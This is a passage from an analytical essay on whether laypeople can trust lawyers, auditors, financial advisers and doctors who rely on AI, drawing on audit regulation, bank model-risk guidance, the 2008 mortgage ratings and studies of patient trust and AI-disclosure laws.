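Jurors may gain a reason for belief that patients lack, because an opponent who has looked for mistakes and found none provides some evidence that there are none. How much depends on how likely the opponent was to find a mistake. Suppose that 5% of claims contain a serious error and that opponents never object to sound ones. These invented figures show what their silence would be worth:

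| What the opponent can do | Chance of finding an error | Chance of an error if the opponent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Look up and read every cited case | 90% | 0.5% |
| Test an opaque program on known cases | 60% | 2.1% |
| Question the expert, without access to the program | 20% | 4.0% |
| Nothing | 0% | 5.0% |

When a diligent opponent does not challenge a citation, the risk that it is wrong falls to about a tenth. The same silence barely changes the risk that an opaque calculation is wrong if the opponent cannot test it. The adversarial system therefore helps jurors most with claims the expert could easily have checked herself, and least where they depend most heavily on AI.

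The opponent also has to check the citations and expert evidence, which some may be unable to do. Someone without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, and a defendant with little money may not be able to hire an expert to test software. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a dispute in which the lawyers on both sides had relied on AI. If two lawyers use similar models, the second may accept a case invented by the first lawyer's model, or misread a real case in the same way.

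Even a good objection may not persuade the jury. Weeks's lawyers called the best-qualified expert at the trial, who explained why the prosecution's examples were wrong, but the jurors believed the other experts. When a judge lets a witness testify as an expert, jurors have a reason to defer to that witness, and Satta points out that this is misleading if the judge should have kept the witness out. Furman's report raises a similar concern about AI evidence, which may be harder for the other side to challenge than a person's opinion. It suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

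A juror can have better grounds than a patient for believing an expert who used AI, provided that the other side had access to the system, could afford to test it, and told the jury the results. If the other side cross-examined the expert only about her career, the juror has about the same grounds as the patient.

A litigant whose own lawyer uses AI benefits less from an opponent's checks. An opponent who exposes an invented case protects the court, but the client loses the argument that relied on it, and the judge may distrust the rest of the brief. The opponent also has little reason to mention a good argument that the client's lawyer missed. When a lawyer drafts a will or advises a tenant not to sue, there may be no opponent at all. Such clients can ask for links to the cases behind the advice and confirm that they exist. Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking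 AI's legal work against court records. It is harder for a client to judge whether a real case supports the advice, and for that he still needs a lawyer who has read the case.

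## Evidence from finance on auditors, advisers and model checks

In finance, claims from AI systems reach laypeople mainly through auditors and financial advisers. An AI system may help an auditor check a company's accounts, and investors then rely on the auditor's opinion that the accounts are fair. It may also help an adviser choose investments, and a saver then relies on the adviser's recommendation. If the recommendation is for a pension, the saver may wait 20 years to see how it turned out.

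Neither expert learns quickly whether the tool was right. An auditor who misses an inflated profit may find out only if the company corrects its accounts or collapses, and many of these errors probably never come to light. An adviser sees how her clients' investments perform, but luck can make it hard to judge her advice for a very long time.

Suppose an AI tool really adds an average of one percentage point a year to a portfolio's return, but luck moves each year's result up or down with a standard deviation of five points. After ten years, the portfolio still has a 26% chance of having done worse than it would have without the tool. A useless tool has the same 26% chance of appearing to add at least a point a year. Telling the two apart with the usual statistical confidence would take about 100 years of results. A clinic can gather evidence faster by seeing more patients, because one patient's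 mole has no effect on another's. An adviser with 10,000 clients gains little extra evidence from having so many if the clients hold similar investments, because their good and bad years coincide.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Long before modern AI, investors depended on models they had not checked. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold them in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large number of borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used statistical models to estimate how likely that was, and gave most top layers their highest rating, AAA. Many investors relied on the rating and bought the securities without examining the loans.

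The models understated how much defaults move together. For example, a bundle might hold 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and have a top layer that loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently, the top layer has about a 0.08% chance of losing money. But defaults may depend on house prices. If prices have a 90% chance of holding up, in which case 6% of borrowers default, and a 10% chance of falling, in which case 46% default, the average default rate is still 10%. The top layer's chance of losing money, however, rises to 10%, more than 100 times as high.

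The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006. Defaults were also far more common than the models predicted. Nate Silver writes in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that S&P put the five-year risk of default at 0.12% for AAA-rated collateralised debt obligations (bundles of pieces of other securities), but about 28% defaulted.

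One housing crash caused most of the losses, but that doesn't mean the models were merely unlucky. Even a single crash is strong evidence against a model under which crashes are almost impossible, though it is weak evidence about whether they come every 10 years or every 30.

The parallel with AI holds in several ways. Investors trusted the agencies, the agencies trusted their models, and the results came too late to correct either. A second agency's rating added little, because the agencies drew on similar data from years when house prices had mostly risen. But people could have understood the rating models. An analyst could have changed the assumption about defaults and seen the ratings fall. The agencies also had a reason not to look too hard, since the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings. The crisis shows that a chain of trust can fail badly even when its model can be understood.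 The same mistaken assumption would be harder to find in an opaque model.

### What audit firms measured

Auditors traditionally check a sample of a company's transactions, whereas an AI tool can score all of them. Suppose a company has a million entries in its books and 100 are fraudulent. An auditor who examines 60 entries at random has a 0.6% chance of finding at least one fraud. If a tool flags 80% of the fraudulent entries and 1% of the honest ones, and she picks her 60 at random from those it flagged, her chance rises to 38%, even though more than 99% of the flagged entries are honest. But she would have little reason to examine the unflagged entries, which include the other 20 frauds.

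Little is known about whether real tools do this well. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, but none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality once they were in use. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. Only one reported usage against targets, and only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their approval documents.

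When the review came out, the firms did not know whether AI had made their audits more reliable, so they could not have told an investor who asked. These findings don't show that the tools were bad, and the firms' practice may have improved since they supplied their answers in 2024.

Inspection results can't easily show whether a tool improves audits. According to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026), the FRC inspected 116 audits for its latest annual review and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements. If a tool raised that share to 84%, the FRC would have to inspect about 1,900 audits, half of them done with the tool, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 16 years at the present rate, and firms would have replaced the tool long before then. Firms could learn faster by planting known errors in copies of old accounts and counting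 how many their auditors find with and without the tool, much as medical researchers have done with diagnoses.

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on newer systems, covering generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps with some independence. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) accepts that firms usually cannot examine the data on which a language model was trained. It does not rule out such models, but says that firms may need to test their outputs more. It also allows a firm to tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole would still be less likely to miss something important. This is close to the reliabilist's position, and it makes sense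 only if the firm knows roughly how often the tool errs. Yet the guidance says only that monitoring a tool's performance "may provide valuable information".

One of its invented examples is stricter, requiring an auditor to read the minutes of a company's board meetings herself even though a tool has summarised them. This protects investors from a bad summary but gives up much of the time the tool could have saved.

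The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures, although inspectors had seen little of it on the audits they examined. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern and monitor these tools. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the FRC has made clear that individuals remain accountable and must be able to explain and justify their use of AI if it investigates them.

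Two more pieces of guidance followed in November. The international standard-setter for auditing issued the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools, as Umesh (2026) reports in *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management*. The FRC issued guidance on auditors' independence. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes its warning to firms not to exaggerate their AI in order to sell audit clients other services. An auditor who hopes to sell a company more work has a reason to be lenient when checking its accounts, however good her software is.

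### How auditors respond to AI estimates

Auditors seem to give AI too little weight when it disagrees with the company they are auditing, whereas doctors in experiments often follow wrong AI advice. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate of a hard-to-measure value. All the auditors received the same evidence, but some believed it came from a human specialist and others believed it came from their firm's AI system. Those who believed it came from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the company's estimate.

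This could cost investors money. Suppose a company values its loans at £50 million and the auditor's AI system puts them at £42 million. If the system is right and the auditor asks for a reduction of only £5 million, the accounts still overstate the loans by £3 million. But the experiment does not show that the auditors were wrong to be cautious, because that depends on whether the system's record was as good as a specialist's. Few auditors can have known whether it was, because their firms measured so little.

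The auditors may have used the source as a shortcut instead. *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) suggests that auditors are most likely to do this when they are not thinking hard about the evidence.

A good record may not fully persuade people to rely on an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied whether advice came from a person or an algorithm, the adviser's past accuracy, and whether the decision concerned running a business or reporting its finances. A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased people's reliance on an algorithm less than their reliance on a person, and the gap was wider for financial reporting. People who must defend a figure to a regulator may find it easier to say that they followed a specialist than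 an algorithm. If so, holding individuals accountable for AI could make them more careful with bad advice but also slower to accept good advice.

How a firm describes its system matters too. In the first of two experiments in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford found that auditors were more willing to rely on an algorithm that could learn. The ability to learn is a doubtful reason for confidence unless someone retests the algorithm as it changes.

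Even a correct objection from the auditor helps investors only if the company changes its accounts. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives, most of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers, judged the value of a fictitious company's patent. Executives whose imagined company itself used AI accepted larger corrections from the auditor. These experiments all used invented companies, so they measured what people would do with an estimate, not whether investors got more accurate accounts.

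### Advisers and savers

Evidence on financial advisers is much thinner. One fairly relevant study, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019) by Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi, examined an Indian brokerage that offered clients a program for spreading their money across shares. Clients who had held only a few shares diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who were already well diversified benefited less and traded more. But the program used conventional optimisation and gave its recommendations directly to clients, so the study does not show how savers fare when a human adviser consults an AI system and passes on its conclusions in her own words.

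To study how AI affects financial advice without waiting decades, researchers could randomly give some advisers an AI system, present all of them with the same imaginary clients, and compare the fees, diversification and risk of the portfolios they recommend. Fees are especially informative because their effect is nearly certain. If £100,000 earns 5% a year, it grows to about £265,000 in 20 years, but an extra annual fee of one percentage point reduces that to about £219,000. A saver can calculate the effect of that fee in minutes, but confirming that advice raises returns by one percentage point a year could take a century.

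### How banks check their models

Since neither the adviser nor the saver can learn much from results, somebody has to check the model in other ways. Banks call this model risk management. Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the US central bank and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, set out the approach that American banks followed for 15 years. Suppose a bank's adviser tells a saver that a portfolio has only a 1% chance of losing more than £2,000 on any given day, and that the figure comes from the bank's own model. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would check the model roughly as follows:

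1. The developers write down what the model is for, which data and assumptions it uses, and where it performs poorly. They test it in unusual market conditions as well as ordinary ones.
2. Before the bank uses the model, people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval validate it. They ask whether the design makes sense and whether the data resemble the bank's own portfolios. They also make small changes to the inputs to see whether the output jumps. If the flaws are serious enough, the bank should reject the model.
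3. Once the model is in use, staff monitor it, compare it with other models and review it at least once a year. They also record each time someone overrides it and whether the override improved the result. If overrides consistently help, the model probably needs repair.
4. Staff compare the model's forecasts with what happened, which is called back-testing. In a year of 250 trading days, the portfolio should lose more than £2,000 on two or three. If it did so on ten, the model would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of that under a correct model is less than 1 in 3,000.

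At every step, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people outside the development team. They need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. A validator at a rating agency in 2006 might have asked what would happen if house prices fell nationwide, but the question would have changed nothing unless she also had enough influence to delay a very profitable line of business. The guidance says that the people who use a model are unlikely to object when it errs in their favour.

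Back-testing works well for daily losses but badly for a 20-year forecast. The guidance recommends monitoring early warning signs and results over shorter periods in the meantime, but says these are no substitute for back-testing. A model can also pass its daily tests through years of calm markets and then fail in the first crash.

### What applies now

In April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but it is looser. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it lets each bank decide how often to validate its models. It also says regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act if poor model management makes a bank unsafe or breaks the law.

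The new guidance covers conventional AI models but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has detailed guidance on checking a machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default, but not on checking a chatbot that its advisers ask which fund suits a client. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that banks must still manage the risks of such systems under their general duties, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. But the models that are hardest to validate have the least specific guidance. The guidance doesn't apply at all to advisers who don't work for a bank.

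The process also doesn't work well for a model that many firms share. Under the guidance, each bank should consider whether its own models rely on the same data or assumptions, but a bank can't see what its competitors use. If ten banks buy one supplier's model and each validates it carefully, all ten may miss the same flaw. Language models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors, so buying from different suppliers may not help much.

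Sharing a model can cause a further problem in finance that does not arise in medicine, because financial advice can change the prices the model predicts, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on a mole. If one adviser follows her AI system's advice to sell a fund's shares, the price will hardly move. If thousands of advisers get the same advice on the same morning, their sales could push the price down, and clients who sell that afternoon will get less than the model assumed. Validating the model on past prices would not reveal this problem, because those prices date from before its users were all trading on its advice.

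### What the saver gains from checks he never sees

On the reliabilist view, a saver is entitled to believe the adviser's claims if model risk management makes them reliable, whether or not he has heard of it. But it makes some claims more reliable than others, and the adviser may make them all with equal confidence. A bank that back-tests its daily loss estimates has good grounds for telling him how much his portfolio might lose on an ordinary bad day. It has weaker grounds for telling him how much he would lose in a crash, and very weak grounds for promising that an AI-chosen fund will beat the market over 20 years.

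The process also gives him validators who can answer for their tests, but they may not be testing whether the model serves his interests. The 2011 guidance says that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". That is true when a bank uses a model to choose which loans to make, but when it uses one to pick a saver's investments, the saver bears most of the loss. A model that steered clients towards expensive funds could easily pass validation if the bank had designed it to increase revenue. His entitlement depends on whether anyone checked that the recommendations were good for clients, and the guidance does not clearly call for that check.

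If he needs evidence of his own, knowing that the bank validates its models gives him little. Investors in 2006 also knew that the rating agencies had models, analysts and official recognition. He would learn more if he knew whether the validators had ever stopped the bank from using a profitable model, but banks seldom publish that. He can at least ask the adviser what the recommended fund costs, how much it would have lost in 2008, and whether she would recommend it without the AI system. He can check the first two answers against the fund's published documents.

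## What laypeople are told about AI use and how they respond

A saver would think to ask his adviser about an AI system only if he suspected she used one. Many patients also don't know whether AI is used in their care. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a hospital in Liège, Belgium. Four said that AI had played a part in their diagnosis, 35 said it had not, and 12 were unsure. The survey recorded only what the men believed, so some of the 35 may have been wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, doctors rarely tell patients when AI has contributed materially to a finding.

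Ideally, people who learn that an expert used AI would trust her more if it made her advice more reliable and less if it made her advice worse. But researchers have often told people that a doctor used AI without saying how accurate it was, so their experiments mainly show how people react to being told that AI was used.

### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for invented family doctors. The advertisements differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. Participants gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

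| What the advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered every rating, but only slightly. If one person saw no mention of AI and another saw "AI for diagnosis", the first would find the doctor more trustworthy about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

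The ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI, which is hard to defend. Using software to book appointments has no bearing on whether a doctor can recognise a melanoma. Someone might avoid the practice because they worry about the privacy of their records, but that is no reason to think the doctor less competent. *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (Reis and colleagues, University of Würzburg, 2025) suggests that people may fear doctors will trust AI blindly. That would be a sensible worry about diagnosis, but it makes little sense for administration.

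The experiment may exaggerate how patients would react to their own doctor. Participants may have disliked seeing a doctor promote AI in an advertisement, and they knew almost nothing else about her. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025) describes focus groups on heart care in which most participants said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some said they might think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. But people may present themselves as more open-minded in a group discussion than they are when they rate a stranger.

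### Doctors who judge first

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, studied how patients' trust depends on whether and how a doctor uses AI. They asked people in Germany to imagine four eye appointments, including an emergency with a detached retina. In the first experiment, 489 participants read about a doctor who worked without AI, used AI that highlighted features of the retinal images, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Their average trust in the doctor's decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting alone and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

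Many participants wrote that doctors might rely too much on AI. Some wanted the doctor to state her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 570 people. Trust averaged 5.17 without AI. With AI, it depended on when the doctor saw the output:

| What the AI did | Doctor saw its output alongside the images | Doctor judged first |
|---|---|---|
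| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

An AI's suggested diagnosis lowered participants' trust in a doctor's decisions only when the doctor saw it alongside the images. If she made her own judgment before seeing the suggestion, participants trusted her decisions at least as much as those of a doctor who didn't use AI.

This preference is well founded, because a doctor who forms her own opinion provides a second source of evidence. The patient benefits only if she acts on a disagreement with the AI or tells him about it.

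It is less clear that people should prefer AI that only highlights features. Such a system leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, and whether that is better for the patient depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate. Participants could not tell which was more accurate, because the descriptions did not include the AI's accuracy.

How the doctor used AI had less effect on whether participants would follow her advice, and no significant effect in the first experiment. However, every imagined appointment ended with a worrying finding that needed action, so following the advice was the cautious choice. Schaffernak and colleagues think the effects might have been larger with reassuring results. A patient told that his mole is benign could ask for a biopsy if he doubted the AI.

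The participants were about 25 years old on average, and most were employees studying part-time, so older eye patients might respond differently. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 189 of 850 respondents for answering incorrectly when asked what the AI had done or whether the doctor had judged first. Including them did not change the overall pattern, but real patients could easily miss such details too, especially when anxious about a diagnosis.

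### When people know how accurate the AI is

Many people would rather doctors not use AI for difficult cases. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) reports a survey of 524 American adults about complex diagnoses. About 63% most trusted a doctor working alone, 27% preferred a doctor who judged first and then consulted AI, and 8% preferred AI to judge first and a doctor to check it.

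This preference could harm patients. In Microsoft's simulation of very hard cases, the AI system was right more than twice as often as generalist doctors. If real cases are similar, people who insist on an unaided generalist for their hardest problems are rejecting AI where it would help most. But few of them can have known such figures, so the survey doesn't show that they would ignore good evidence.

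Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, did give people information about accuracy. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person chose between six pairs of visits, which differed at random in the AI's performance and five other features. These are the average effects on the chance that someone chose a visit:

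| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
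| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

People's trust in the diagnosis followed almost the same pattern. Laypeople can therefore respond sensibly to evidence of reliability when they get it in a form they understand.

Performance has the largest effect partly because the baseline is an AI worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present does. People may have good reasons to want a clinician there, such as to ask questions. But if they mainly expect the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes, they probably overestimate the benefit, given how often doctors in trials followed wrong advice.

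Participants were no less willing to choose an AI system trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people than one whose training data were undisclosed. This is reasonable if they assumed the undisclosed data were just as skewed. But if they thought good overall performance was enough, they were mistaken, because the system could still do badly on dark skin.

Every visit in this experiment involved AI, so the experiment cannot show whether a good accuracy figure would cancel the penalty Reis and colleagues found for mentioning AI at all.

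### What patients say they want to know

In Liège, 36 of the 51 men surveyed agreed that AI could improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Only 23 wanted doctors to use it to diagnose them, while 23 were unsure and five were against it. Koshmanova and colleagues then interviewed 16 patients, alone or in groups, and the patients disagreed about whether doctors should mention AI.

One patient said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and compared him to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about either. The comparison works only if the patient has good reason to think the hospital tests its tools, because he may not find out for years that a scan missed a tumour, whereas a householder can see whether the tap still leaks.

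Another patient wanted to be told about the use of AI so that he would know the opinion was the doctor's own but influenced by AI. This is a good reason to want disclosure, because it would help him understand what the opinion was based on.

The 11 doctors whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed were also divided. One radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. Several worried that patients who saw the AI's false alarms would become anxious and have unnecessary procedures. In Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025), *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, the 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors interviewed were more confident about being open about AI use, which they saw as important for keeping patients' trust.

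A participant in another focus group, described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. Patients can reasonably leave such choices to a surgeon. But a surgeon chooses a suture after the diagnosis, while an AI system may have produced the diagnosis itself.

### Why silence pays

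People also trust experts in other professions less when those experts disclose that they use AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the AI's output or that the AI had only done proofreading.

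The drop was even larger when somebody else exposed the AI use. That reaction is reasonable if the expert hid something she should have mentioned, because hiding it is evidence about her honesty. But it deters her from staying silent only if she is likely enough to be caught. Suppose a clinic would lose 3% of its patients by telling them about the classifier, and 20% if somebody else exposed it. On average, the clinic would lose fewer patients by staying silent if the chance of exposure was below 15%.

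Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) proposes three reasons for the penalty. When people hear that someone used AI, they see the method as less typical for the job, the person as less committed to it, and the result as less authentically that person's own. Only commitment has much to do with accuracy, since someone who made less effort may also have checked less. An unusual method can be more accurate than a familiar one, and it matters more to a patient that a diagnosis is correct than that it is entirely the doctor's own work.

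People who avoid experts who disclose AI use may still end up with one who uses it. In a hypothetical city with 100 dermatologists, 80 use a classifier, and 40 of those tell their patients. Of the 60 who say nothing, 40 use one. A patient who picks at random from these 60 has a 67% chance of getting a dermatologist who uses a classifier, compared with 80% if he picked from all 100. He has only modestly reduced the chance that AI affects his diagnosis, and if it does, he won't be told.

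A duty to disclose could change this. If all 80 had to tell their patients and did so, silence would reliably mean that a dermatologist didn't use a classifier. Those who disclosed would also no longer lose patients to colleagues who used the same software in secret. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that if organisations strictly enforce such a policy, the threat of exposure can encourage people to comply.

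### Duties to disclose

The law in some places now requires disclosure, but many rules do not cover an expert who consults AI out of the client's sight. These four rules would treat the dermatologist's classifier differently:

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Does it cover a label that only the dermatologist sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, from January 2026 | A provider uses AI in a health care service or treatment | Yes |
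| Italy, from October 2025 | A professional uses AI in work for a patient or client | Yes |
| Utah, as amended in 2025 | A client interacts with generative AI in a high-risk exchange | No |
| EU AI Act, from August 2026 | A person interacts directly with an AI system | No |

A second Texas law specifically covers diagnosis. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), it lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell their patients and review the records that AI creates. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025) lists penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation.

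The other Texas law, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, may require a disclosure to contain very little. A provider must normally give the notice by the date of the first service, and a link to a web page is enough. A clinic could comply by sending the link before the patient's first appointment, long before anyone photographed his mole.

More American states may require doctors to tell patients about AI use or get their consent. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted over 40 bills on AI in clinical care in 25 states early in 2026, many of which include such a requirement. Existing consent law may also require disclosure where no statute mentions AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that under UK and EU law, patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment.

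Italy's law covers the widest range of professions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) says that it requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. Ius Laboris, an alliance of law firms, explains that lawyers, engineers and architects must also tell their clients, in clear and simple language, when they use AI. MediaLaws' *Trust at the core* adds that they must explain the type, function and limits of the AI tools.

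Elsewhere, rules about lawyers and expert witnesses often protect the court instead of the client. The disclosure requirements in *Weber* and in New South Wales, for example, don't help someone who asks a lawyer whether to sue and never goes to court.

Savers have even fewer specific protections. The American guidance on bank models and the British guidance for auditors cover how firms test and oversee their systems, not what they tell clients. Under the EU AI Act, a saver who types a question into a bank's chatbot must be able to learn that it is AI, but the same rule does not require a human adviser to tell him that she put his question to a chatbot before their meeting.

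### What a useful disclosure would say

A general notice that "this clinic uses AI" gives a patient a reason to ask questions, but he can't judge from it how far to trust his own diagnosis. At the invented clinic, patients with a "benign" label would all get the same notice, even though their chance of cancer is about 3% if the dermatologist independently agreed with the label and about 31% if she disagreed.

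The dermatologist could tell the first patient: "I thought your mole was benign before I saw the program's answer, and the program agreed. When that happens, we're right about 97% of the time." He would then know what the AI did, whether she had judged independently and how much doubt remained. He would also need to know whether the figure came from patients with skin like his. If nobody had measured accuracy for such patients, she should say so, because he might then want a biopsy.

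Reviews of medical consent recommend telling patients some of the same things. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) says that clinicians should explain what the language model does, how far a person reviews its output, what uncertainty remains and whether patient information leaves the institution. The last point matters for privacy but does not help the patient judge whether the diagnosis is right.

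A doctor who explained every program she used would waste time and could bury the important facts. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that routine grammar correction may not need individual disclosure, but a risk estimate for a particular patient does. On that principle, the clinic could mention its appointment software in a general notice and have the dermatologist mention the classifier when she gives the diagnosis. She could explain it in a few sentences and offer the test results to anyone who wanted them.

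Such a disclosure might also reduce the trust that experts lose by admitting they use AI. Schilke and Reimann found that saying a person had reviewed the AI's output did not help, but Schaffernak and colleagues found that trust recovered when the doctor had made a judgment before seeing the AI's. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison. Still, people may reasonably find an independent opinion more reassuring than a vague promise of review. Researchers could test this by giving patients either a general notice or a specific explanation from doctors whose accuracy with AI they had already measured. They could consider the specific explanation successful if it raised patients' trust in the more accurate doctors and lowered it in the others.
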